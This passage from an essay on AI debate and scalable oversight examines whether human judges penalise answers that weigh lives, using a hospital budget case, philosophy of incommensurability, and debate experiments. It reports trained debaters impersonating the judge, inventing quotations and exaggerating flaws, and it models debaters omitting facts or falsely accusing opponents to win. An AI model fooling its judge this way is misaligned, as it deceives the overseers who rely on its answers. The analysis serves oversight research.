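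The New Zealand result is some of the best evidence that moral commitments can affect how people judge the quality of research. But elimination had kept deaths low there, so participants may reasonably have thought that research challenging it was less useful. The proposals also differed in which policy they questioned, not in whether they openly weighed lives against other things. Participants could therefore have given the lower rating because they opposed the likely conclusion, even if they had no objection to weighing lives.

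*Tetlock and Taboo* also summarises a study that kept a politician's position on abortion the same but varied what the politician said about tradeoffs. The politician either denied that there was one, acknowledged it and said the right answer was uncertain, or explained at length why both sides had legitimate concerns. The politician's own side trusted and respected them less as the explanation became more complex, and the other side did not like them any better. People who were deeply ambivalent about abortion, however, preferred the politicians who discussed the tradeoff. The study measured trust and respect, so it does not show whether anyone thought the arguments were worse. If verdicts on AI answers follow the same pattern, λ would be largest among judges who already agree with an answer's conclusion, and could be negative among those who have not made up their minds.

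## When refusing to weigh is a sound judgment

A judge may be right to mark down the hospital answer for comparing patients. Some philosophers argue that certain comparisons damage the thing compared, or that a decent person would not stop to make them. There are also practical reasons to follow a rule without weighing each case, and to distrust clever arguments for breaking it. If any of these reasons applies to the hospital case, the lower mark partly reflects good judgment, and an AI system trained to ignore that judgment would give worse advice.

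### Putting a price on a friend

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to make some comparisons is part of having a friend or a spouse. Most people would refuse a million dollars to end a close friendship and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many people move away for a better-paid job and let a friendship lapse, and nobody is indignant. Raz explained the difference by what the acts symbolise. Taking cash to stop seeing a friend shows a lack of respect for them, while taking a distant job only shows that life includes work as well as friendship.

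Raz then asked what a person must believe for the refusal to express respect. They can't believe the friendship is worth the same as the money or less. Nor can they believe it is worth more, because then they should be happy to buy a friendship at a good price, and they aren't. Raz concluded that they must believe the two can't be compared, and that only people who believe this are capable of friendship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability. On this view, a person who ranks money above friends has given up the possibility of friendship but hasn't made a mistake.

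Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replied that someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar is still a friend. Incomparability is also a poor way to express respect because it is symmetrical, so calling friendship and money incomparable doesn't rank friendship above money. For example, people who find a career in law incomparable with one as a clarinettist don't show high regard for the clarinet by doing so.

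In Chang's alternative, a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a million dollars if it would still be better however much money somebody added. This is a comparison, and it still explains why a friend turns the money down. It also allows for exceptions. Chang thought a stilted acquaintance with the local butcher, though a friendship of sorts, was less valuable than a million dollars' worth of goods. Raz had admitted that a ranking could explain people's refusals but denied that it described how they value their friends.

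This dispute mostly doesn't apply to the hospital case, even if Raz was right. In these arguments "money" stands for ordinary things people buy, such as cars and cruises. Chang points out that if a million dollars would pay for an operation to save someone's mother, its value in that choice is the value of the mother's life. The hospital's million would pay for care that saves other patients, so by the same reasoning its value is the value of their lives.

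Raz's defence also depends on who is choosing. A parent who calculated what their child's life was worth might fail as a parent, but an administrator has duties to every patient. Hospital budgets also resemble the exchanges that Raz thought people accept. As Chang explains the distinction, many people would refuse any amount of money to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine.

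Some judges may object to measuring sacred values more than to comparing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), two things can be ranked even if they have no common unit. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not say exactly how much longer. A judge could similarly reject any dollar figure for a life and still agree that saving two patients is better than saving one.

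### One thought too many

Bernard Williams made a related point about motives in 1981. A man sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one. Williams thought that if the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". He should save her because she is his wife. If she learned that he had deliberated, she might reasonably feel hurt, even though he reached the right conclusion. Tetlock's participants similarly thought less of Robert for deliberating before he saved Johnny.

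Philosophers disagree about how much the husband should ignore. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore's view that his wife's danger should drive everything else from his mind. Raja Halwani replied that this "sounds terrible". A man can act from love and still notice other things, such as a third person he could save on the way.

Williams's objection is about someone with a personal tie who has seconds to act. The hospital's administrator has no such tie to the child and has asked two advisers for help with the decision. An adviser who declined to think about the other patients would withhold the help the administrator asked for. If the child's mother had asked how to cope with the decision, a comparison with other people's children might well be one thought too many, and a judge could fairly mark down an answer that made it.

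The objection also doesn't show that the husband's reasoning is wrong. A judge may think worse of him for working out that he is permitted to save his wife, but that is no reason to think his conclusion doesn't follow.

### Rules for people who might fool themselves

Another defence of refusing to weigh is that, although everything can be compared, people often do it badly. According to Baron and Leshner, utilitarian philosophers since Mill have argued that people should sometimes follow a rule without exceptions because they are so poor at recognising justified exceptions. Most political terrorists believe they serve the greater good, and in hindsight almost none of them were right. A person who feels sure that an act of terrorism is justified should therefore distrust the feeling and keep to the rule.

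Suppose a hospital has a rule against withdrawing a treatment it has promised, and breaking the rule would be justified in 10 of every 1,000 cases. An administrator who calculates each time recognises nine of those ten, but also wrongly breaks the rule in 10% of the other 990, perhaps because the savings make the department look good. That makes 100 mistakes, while an administrator who never breaks the rule makes only ten. If breaking the rule were justified in 500 of the 1,000 cases, the calculating administrator would still make 100 mistakes with the same error rates, and the strict one would make 500.

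Refusing to weigh is easiest to defend when exceptions are rare and the person doing the weighing stands to gain. People who run hospital budgets routinely have to choose between patients, so a rule against comparing patients would often fail.

A judge is also in a better position than the administrator in this example, because a person tempted to break a rule has only their own reasoning to rely on, while a judge can ask for the figures and check them. The case for a strict rule is itself a comparison of results, so anyone who relies on it has to consider evidence that exceptions have become common.

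### Arguments from a more skilled persuader

Checking an argument helps less when the speaker is much better at arguing than the judge is at finding mistakes. A person who knows little algebra can reasonably reject a proof that 1 equals 2 without finding the faulty step. Scott Alexander defends a broader version of this response in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He would agree that a good argument that historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age made sense, and then refuse to change his position.

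This follows from Bayes' rule. A convincing argument should multiply the judge's odds by the ratio of how often true arguments convince them to how often false ones do. Suppose a judge is 20% confident in a claim. If true and false arguments each convince the judge 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 20%. If false arguments instead convince the judge only 30% of the time, the ratio is 3 and confidence should rise to 43%. How much an argument should move the judge therefore depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones. They may do this poorly when an AI system wrote the arguments.

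This is a strong defence of ignoring an argument, but it applies to arguments that refuse to weigh as well as to those that weigh. An AI system that can write a convincing but false comparison of patients can presumably also write a convincing but misleading speech about a priceless child. A judge who doubts both should fall back on what they believed beforehand. To discount only the weighing answer, the judge needs a reason to think they are worse at spotting mistakes in that kind of argument. They might have one, because comparisons often rely on survival rates and costs that few people can check from memory. But the refusing answer can mislead by leaving out the other patients, and that omission is hard to spot too.

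The defence also justifies only keeping one's original estimate, not lowering it. A judge who thought a conclusion was 20% likely to be true has no reason to drop to 5% just because the argument for it was fluent, unless fluency is more common in false arguments than in true ones.

A cautious judge can also require more confidence to act on a recommendation than to believe it is right. Suppose wrongly turning the child away would be nine times as bad as wrongly paying for the transplant. The judge should then turn the child away only if they are more than 90% sure the recommendation is right. At 80%, they should reject it even though they think it is probably right.

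### Where good rules misfire

The main reply to all these defences is that someone still has to decide how to spend limited money. Baron and Leshner observe that no society can devote everything it has to saving lives, protecting the environment or any other single goal. If one group gives infinite value to transplants and another to cancer care, those values can't determine how to divide a budget between the two. Refusing to compare them leaves the decision to habit or to whoever argues loudest, and it hides who goes without.

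Pointing to scarcity doesn't resolve the objection of a judge who thinks the hospital could find the money for everyone. But whether it could is a question about the budget, and the judge can ask for evidence.

Baron suggests that people refuse tradeoffs because they overgeneralise. They agree that "all apples are red" without thinking of green ones, and say they would never trade life for money without noticing that they would cross a busy street to collect a large cheque. In an online questionnaire, Baron and Leshner asked 50 people when they would accept actions such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and let them choose several answers. Respondents accepted the action for economic benefits in 11% of cases and to save a human life in 30%. In 38% of cases, they could imagine no situation in which the action would be acceptable. Some rules that people state without exceptions may therefore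 be meant mainly to forbid trades for money, not choices between patients.

*On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) treats many moral rules as mental shortcuts that produce errors. "Do not knowingly cause a death" is good advice for someone playing a sport or working in a garden. But a government that followed it strictly could never build a highway, because it knows some drivers will die there. Sunstein holds that observers can identify such errors without endorsing any contentious moral view.

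It has proved difficult in practice to tell when a moral short-cut has misfired. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people use such short-cuts but disagree with Sunstein about when they misfire. In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of one had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two thirds chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk. Sunstein regards this as a mistake, while Koehler and Gershoff think it may be reasonable to avoid a safety device that could betray its user. If experts can't agree on a choice between a 2% and a 1.01% risk of death, a standard for AI judges should not depend on which action is right.

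### A test that does not depend on settling ethics

A narrower standard applies only to the judge's beliefs about the argument. Judges make an error if they change their view of a factual claim, or of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, only because the speaker weighed the tradeoff openly. Rejecting the recommended action need not be an error. In the airbag experiment, it would be wrong to say that 1.01% was the larger risk, but not necessarily wrong to understand the figures and still prefer the first car.

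Openly weighing one life against others can be evidence about a speaker's reliability, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence must be to justify a given change of mind. Suppose an AI system reports that the million dollars needed to save a child would save two other patients. A judge would be 90% confident in this figure if it appeared in a list of costs, but is only 40% confident when the system uses it to weigh the patients against the child. The judge's odds that the figure is true have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 0.67 to 1. That fall is justified only if a system with a false figure is 13.5 times as likely to weigh openly as a system with a true one. A judge with no evidence of such a large difference has made an error.

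No such excuse is available for logic. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who stated them or why.

People sometimes have good reasons to set accurate information aside. Tetlock and colleagues note that US courts exclude some evidence that would help jurors reach the right verdict, because fair procedure also matters. A juror who follows an instruction to disregard evidence can still believe it. Similarly, a person judging an AI's argument may think that a hospital should never decide by counting patients, and still accept that the count is correct.

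The hospital answer that favours the other patients makes four claims before it reaches its recommendation:

1. The million dollars would save two other patients.
2. The transplant would save one child.
3. The hospital can pay for only one of these.
4. The hospital should save as many patients as it can.

The first three claims are factual and the fourth is moral. Together they imply that the hospital should fund the other care. The table shows how the criterion applies to reasons a judge might give for marking the answer down.

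| Judge's reason | Is it an error? |
|---|---|
| The hospital owes the child a transplant, whatever it could do for others | No, the judge rejects claim 4 |
| The survival figures have no good source | No, if the judge would doubt them in any answer |
| Anyone who counts patients like this must have the figures wrong | Yes, without evidence that such speakers are less accurate |
| The conclusion doesn't follow, though it would have if the comparison had been left unstated | Yes |
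| The wording would hurt the child's parents | No, but it is a complaint about style |

A judge who finds the conclusion unacceptable may reasonably reject claim 4, since a valid argument with an unacceptable conclusion must have a false premise. But the judge can't reject claim 1 for the same reason, because the number of patients the money would save doesn't depend on what the hospital ought to do.

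The criterion is deliberately lenient. It excuses a judge who accepts all the facts but still sacrifices a thousand patients for one, which many people would call a terrible mistake. To apply it, someone would have to ask judges separately about the figures, the reasoning and the recommendation.

Judges can make the same errors in favour of the answer that calls a child's life priceless. For example, a judge might believe after reading it that no other patient will lose care, which is a factual error. Preferring the answer because the hospital made the child a promise is a moral position.

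## How a penalty for weighing changes an AI debate

In a debate, the opposing side can help a judge avoid these errors. If one AI system claims that the hospital can fund the transplant without anyone else losing care, its opponent can point to the budget. Debate relies on such corrections, but a penalty for weighing puts the side making them at a disadvantage, because that side has to bring up the other patients.

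### The assumption that lies are easy to refute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the debate method in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called this an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. They hoped that, if the claim holds, two debaters who play as well as possible will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

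Suppose a debater falsely claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a million dollars, and the judge has no time to add them up. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. At least one of those totals must also be false, and the opponent says which. After ten such steps the two sides disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

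They also gave a mathematical argument for the power of debate. It replaces the judge with a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. With one debater, the answer to question q is yes if some statement x makes H accept. With an opponent who can reply with any statement y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means some opening statement wins no matter how the opponent replies. With enough rounds, perfect play can answer any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In the paper's one experiment, two systems competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

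The argument depends on H answering the last small question correctly. In the hospital debate, that question might be whether a survival figure is right, and a judge who dislikes the comparison may doubt the figure for that reason. Irving and colleagues listed human bias first among their worries. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, no reply may be enough to change the judge's mind. They also cited a study in which strong negative emotions reduced people's tendency to judge arguments by their prior beliefs, and they didn't assume that emotion always makes this bias worse.

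In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell feared that debaters would exploit a judge's biases, but they also thought debate could help judges who are willing to adjust once someone reveals their bias. Debate might then work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and thought it could vary by question.

Irving and Askell also proposed an experiment in which a moral reaction would help. In an earlier study, employers received about 5,000 CVs and responded differently to otherwise identical ones depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Their experiment would add a few steps of debate, since an argument that relied on the name might look so racist that some judges would reject it. Stating a reason openly exposes it to condemnation, which is useful when the reason is bad, but a penalty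 for weighing puts the same pressure on a reason that may be good.

### Leaving the comparison out

The formula from the first section shows how this pressure could affect a debater's choices. The numbers are invented, and the argument is about incentives, not observed behaviour.

Suppose the right answer is to fund the other patients' care. The opponent defends the transplant without weighing anything. An honest debater who compares the patients has a case one unit higher in quality than the opponent's, and leaving out the comparison lowers the quality of that case by 0.6 units. The table gives the honest debater's chance of winning.

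| What the honest debater does | Judge with λ = 0 | Judge with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the patients | 73% | 27% |
| Leaves the comparison out | 60% | 60% |
| Defends the transplant as well | 50% | 50% |

With no penalty, the honest debater should compare the patients. With λ = 2, leaving the comparison out more than doubles the chance of winning. In general, leaving it out helps the debater whenever λ is larger than the resulting loss in quality, which here means any λ above 0.6.

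In this example, omission also raises the chance of the right verdict from 27% to 60%, but it does harm by keeping relevant facts from the judge. The judge may learn that the other care works well and that patients need it, but not that the hospital can spend the million only once, or that the transplant would leave two patients untreated. An omission normally hurts a debater because the other side gains by pointing it out. Here the opponent won't mention the missing facts either, because they would help only the side that left them out.

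Some arguments are weak without the comparison. If omitting it weakens the honest debater's argument by 2.5 units, that debater wins 18% of the time without it and 27% with it. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one so that neither has to lie. A debater with only a 27% chance of winning would do better to defend the transplant too and win half the time, but then the judge would see no disagreement.

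Many experiments rule this out by assigning sides. For example, Carro and colleagues told debaters not to concede or abandon their statement. But the same instructions made winning the primary objective and invited "persuasive rhetoric", so a debater could still leave out whatever the judge disliked.

### Accusing the opponent of pricing a life

Even if a debater avoids weighing, its opponent can try to trigger the penalty by claiming that the debater has put a price on a child's life. If the judge believes this and applies the full penalty of 2, the honest debater's chance falls from 60% to 17%, which is lower than if it had compared the patients openly. Avoiding the comparison is still the better choice unless the accusation works more than about 77% of the time.

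The honest debater can reply that the tradeoff is tragic rather than taboo because there are patients on both sides. If judges admire careful weighing in tragic cases (for instance, λ = −0.5), a judge who accepts this reply has an 82% chance of choosing the side that compares patients. Debate could therefore remove the penalty instead of amplifying it. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements once the other side exposes them, which would make a false accusation risky.

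They also saw that this could fail if a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one. Under their rules, the opponent only has to refute one to win, but a judge who sees the weaker point refuted may still believe the other. An accusation of putting a price on a life is likely to be the emotionally convincing point.

A reply may also come too late. In experiments with code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttals barely changed the results. The post recommends checking whether a judge responds to a critique by verifying something or just takes the critic's word. A judge can verify a complaint about survival figures, but an accusation that an opponent is pricing a life is harder to verify, because both sides may agree on what the opponent said and disagree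 about whether that counts as pricing.

### Judges who are wrong on a small share of questions

If judges will sometimes be wrong in the same direction, the rules of a debate could account for it. Irving (2025) proposed one such set of rules in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

The proposal starts from an imaginary computation that works through every argument and counterargument and asks a person the small questions at the end of each line. This would take far too long, so debate follows only one line. The proposal treats the person as an "oracle", H, that answers questions with some randomness. Asking again can correct random errors but not systematic ones, so the computation has to get around systematic errors by reaching its conclusion through different questions.

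Irving assumes that systematic errors are limited, but that nobody knows where they are. For a question x drawn from a distribution of questions μ,

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε

One debater, Alice, then argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. They follow the usual rules with three additions:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to overrule the human.
2. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.
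3. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

If Alice's case depends on a human error, Bob can overrule the human on that question and supply the right answer. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so some true statements will lose. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when there is an argument that holds even if any ε share of the answers is wrong.

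Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule 100 answers. If Alice could prove the statement through any one of 300 questions, she can still use at least 200 of them. If her proof depends on a single question, such as whether the money would really save two patients, Bob overrules the answer and Alice loses.

Bob can't write a list that covers every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the topic. Cliff answers each question that comes up and is reset every time, so that its answers can't drift during the debate. Cliff is also tested on questions drawn from μ to make sure it doesn't overrule too many. The weakness is that Cliff must have thought through much of the debate before it begins.

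### How training could steer debates towards taboo questions

An error rate of 1% is informative only if we know which questions it covers. Irving warns that the questions trained debaters end up asking people could be very different from those people normally face. If a debater wins whenever the judge makes a certain mistake, training rewards it for reaching questions where that mistake happens. The debater doesn't need a plan to exploit the judge, because training makes winning moves more common.

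Suppose judges make mistakes only on questions that compare a life with something else, and that these make up 0.5% of the questions people normally face, so the judges' error rate is within the 1% limit. If training then shifts the debates until 40% of the questions are of this kind, and judges get all of them wrong, their error rate rises to 40%.

If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can still overrule every answer in the cluster, so debates can't settle anything that depends on comparing lives. If it applies to the questions debaters ask, judges' errors are 40 times the limit and the guarantee no longer holds. Irving notes that developers can always observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

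In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that if AIs are trained on human approval, the errors left in their research will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a small fraction, ε, of the answers it receives are wrong. With ε at 1%, the output of a computation that asks 1,000 questions about hospital spending would stay the same with up to ten wrong answers. If 50 of the questions require judges to weigh lives, and they get 40% of those wrong, the computation receives 20 wrong answers. This definition doesn't require describing an ordinary question, but wrong answers on a topic full of sacred values can still exceed the limit.

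### Do taboo reactions fit the model?

Irving's protocol is meant for errors in unknown places and leaves errors in known places to other methods. Taboo reactions are partly of both kinds. Anyone can guess that organ sales and hospital budgets will provoke them, and questionnaires on protected values can identify more topics. But libertarian students barely reacted to purchases that angered others, and the hospital's choice turns from taboo to tragic when the alternative is patient care instead of staff salaries. A list of sensitive topics would miss some of these reactions and flag many harmless questions.

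The wording of the question also matters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represents human judgment as a function that gives one yes-or-no answer to each question. Such a function can include a penalty for weighing only if "Should the hospital fund the other care?" and "Should the hospital save two patients instead of one child?" count as separate questions. Debaters would then choose between them, and a debater familiar with the judge would choose the wording that wins.

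These reactions are also shared and bias judgments in the same direction, so asking more people does little to correct them. In a comment under Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued for a richer theory of human error. He suggested that tired or rushed judges make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated judges can make very predictable ones. A penalty for weighing is predictable because it always counts against the side that makes the comparison.

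How often judges would exceed the limit depends on what counts as an error. Under the previous section's standard, only false beliefs about the figures or the logic count, so ε could be small even when judges and debaters disagree bitterly. But ε would be large if outrage regularly made judges doubt accurate figures. Carro and colleagues found that people did correct their judgments through debate, but the topics were scientific and technological, where outrage is less likely.

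### Can anyone measure the error rate?

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions that matter have no known right answer. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of teams with more time and expertise, who can sometimes give better answers. This would provide some information about ε. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

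Sacred values cause problems for both methods. An expert team may share the ordinary judges' taboo, and their agreement would then make ε look too small. Raising ε until debate stops working measures only how much error the task can tolerate, so the judges' actual error remains unknown. Errors about factual claims are easier to measure, since a hospital can compare its records of how many patients a treatment has saved with what judges believed after the debate.

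Wei Dai also suspected that Bob would have too much power. The questions relevant to any one problem are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could perhaps overrule all of them. In the hospital example, this power would protect the judge from a misleading comparison of patients, but it would also prevent an accurate comparison from winning.

### A safety case that needs good human input

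The judge's reliability matters most when developers would use debate as evidence that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument for an AI system that does research inside the company that built it. The argument holds only if training produces debaters that play well, good play produces mostly correct answers, the system keeps behaving this way in use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

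Getting correct answers from good play requires good human input. People's judgments must not stray too far from the truth systematically, and the AI model that stands in for them during training must match those judgments closely enough. The sketch proposes trial debates as evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but good judgment there may not carry over to other subjects, where they can check only whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. According to the sketch, human input will probably be among the hardest parts of the case, and the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

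A penalty for weighing is a limited threat to this case because the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments and predicts that moral and emotional biases will matter less in AI research. A hospital or a government that used debate couldn't exclude such questions so easily. The sketch also suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to be biased about. In the hospital debate, this rule could block the honest side's main argument.

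In another comment, Irving separated the question of whether the full computation would give safe results despite small errors from the question of whether training for debate reproduces that computation. Systematic human bias can make the full computation's results unsafe, in which case better training doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, though experts may disagree about some of them. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise includes biased judgment and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

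### Debaters that learn to fool a judge

Training experiments show that AI systems learn to exploit their judges, though on subjects far from sacred values. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In one condition the model, as Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the other, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

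Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

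This success depended on a limit of 150 words per critique. Without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's flaws were catastrophic.

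One version of Bob's instructions said to confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because Bob was rewarded only for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. Against a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. If judges punish anyone who seems to put a price on a life, similar training would probably teach a debater to accuse its opponent of doing so, which takes far fewer than 150 words.

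Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions side by side, as raters in RLHF usually see them. Alice learned to fool the judge faster this way, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In another test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. Bob improved slowly, even though the model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained only to do that. A debater may therefore know that a comparison of patients is accurate and still fail to persuade a reluctant judge.

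Other experiments give some support to the claim that lying is harder. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made judges more accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held, although their arguments for the opposite side could be of better quality. However, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models' persuasiveness will improve faster than their accuracy.

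The hospital's choice is such a question, and Kenton and colleagues warn that debates about value judgments may go differently from debates about maths. Alice's first answer is especially important in their method because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain, developers would discard Bob after training and keep only that answer. The developers therefore don't mind if Bob lies, as long as his criticism makes Alice's answers better. In maths, the answer that leaves Bob least to attack is usually correct, but with a judge who penalises weighing, it may be one that never mentions the other patients.

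## Experiments on human judges with strong prior beliefs

Debate can correct only judges who are willing to change their minds. A judge who believes that no hospital should refuse a child treatment may read both sides and keep the verdict they started with. In the experiments closest to this case, researchers recorded what people believed about a factual question, showed them arguments from AI systems, and checked whether their answers became more accurate. These experiments are relevant only by analogy to the link between a judge's reaction and the verdict, because a mistaken belief about face masks differs from a dislike of weighing lives.

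The first debate experiments mostly used questions about a text. In 2022 Parrish and others found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Michael and others found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024 Khan and others reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that human judges without the text reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Kenton and others used AI judges and found no consistent benefit from debate when judge and debaters had the same information. These studies paid little attention to what judges already believed about the subject.

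### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

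Judges first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, but the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. Afterwards, the judges answered again. The table shows the share of correct answers in 448 sessions of each kind.

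| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could easily be chance, with p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it doesn't show that debate works less well on sceptics.

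Mainstream judges were easier to talk out of a correct answer. When the consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept it in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, both groups usually changed their answer (mainstream judges in 77.5% of sessions, sceptics in 72.1%). The sceptics' views on the pandemic did not make them especially stubborn about particular claims.

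Judges' confidence seems to have mattered more. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those they held with more than 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these high-confidence errors, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. A judge with a sacred value may be more like these confident judges than like the average participant.

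Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, in which judges hear a single adviser, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

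Some of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy could come from how its judges were selected. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well for the debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were only 1.8 points more accurate before reading any arguments, so they don't seem to have known much more about the claims, but they may have been better at judging arguments.

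The debates were also rather dry. Two AI models that classified the debaters' tactics found conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, but very few stories or appeals to empathy. A debater trained to win might accuse its opponent of putting a price on people's lives, and this study provides little evidence of how judges would respond.

### Debates on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They left out politically polarised topics because those often lack an agreed right answer, which makes accuracy hard to measure. Their results are therefore a better guide to how debate informs people than to how it affects those with strong convictions.

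Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Roughly half began with the wrong general belief. Each person took part in only one session, so practice could not favour debate as it might have in the COVID-19 study.

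Among 92 people who answered the same specific question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started with more wrong answers, which left more room for improvement. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, but that group was too small for the gain to be statistically significant.

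Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had changed their general belief, they should have done better on this question too. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. In the combined debate and deliberation data, more confident answers were more accurate: 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, although a threshold of 85 would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts. This method would backfire on questions about sacred values if outrage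 makes people more certain and less accurate.

### Voting and discussion

Developers could also combine several judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues did this after the experiment by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any method with human judges.

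The groups' accuracy rose by 19 points, while their members' individual accuracy rose by about 13. Some of the extra gain may come from how voting works. If each of three judges has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = 3p² − 2p³

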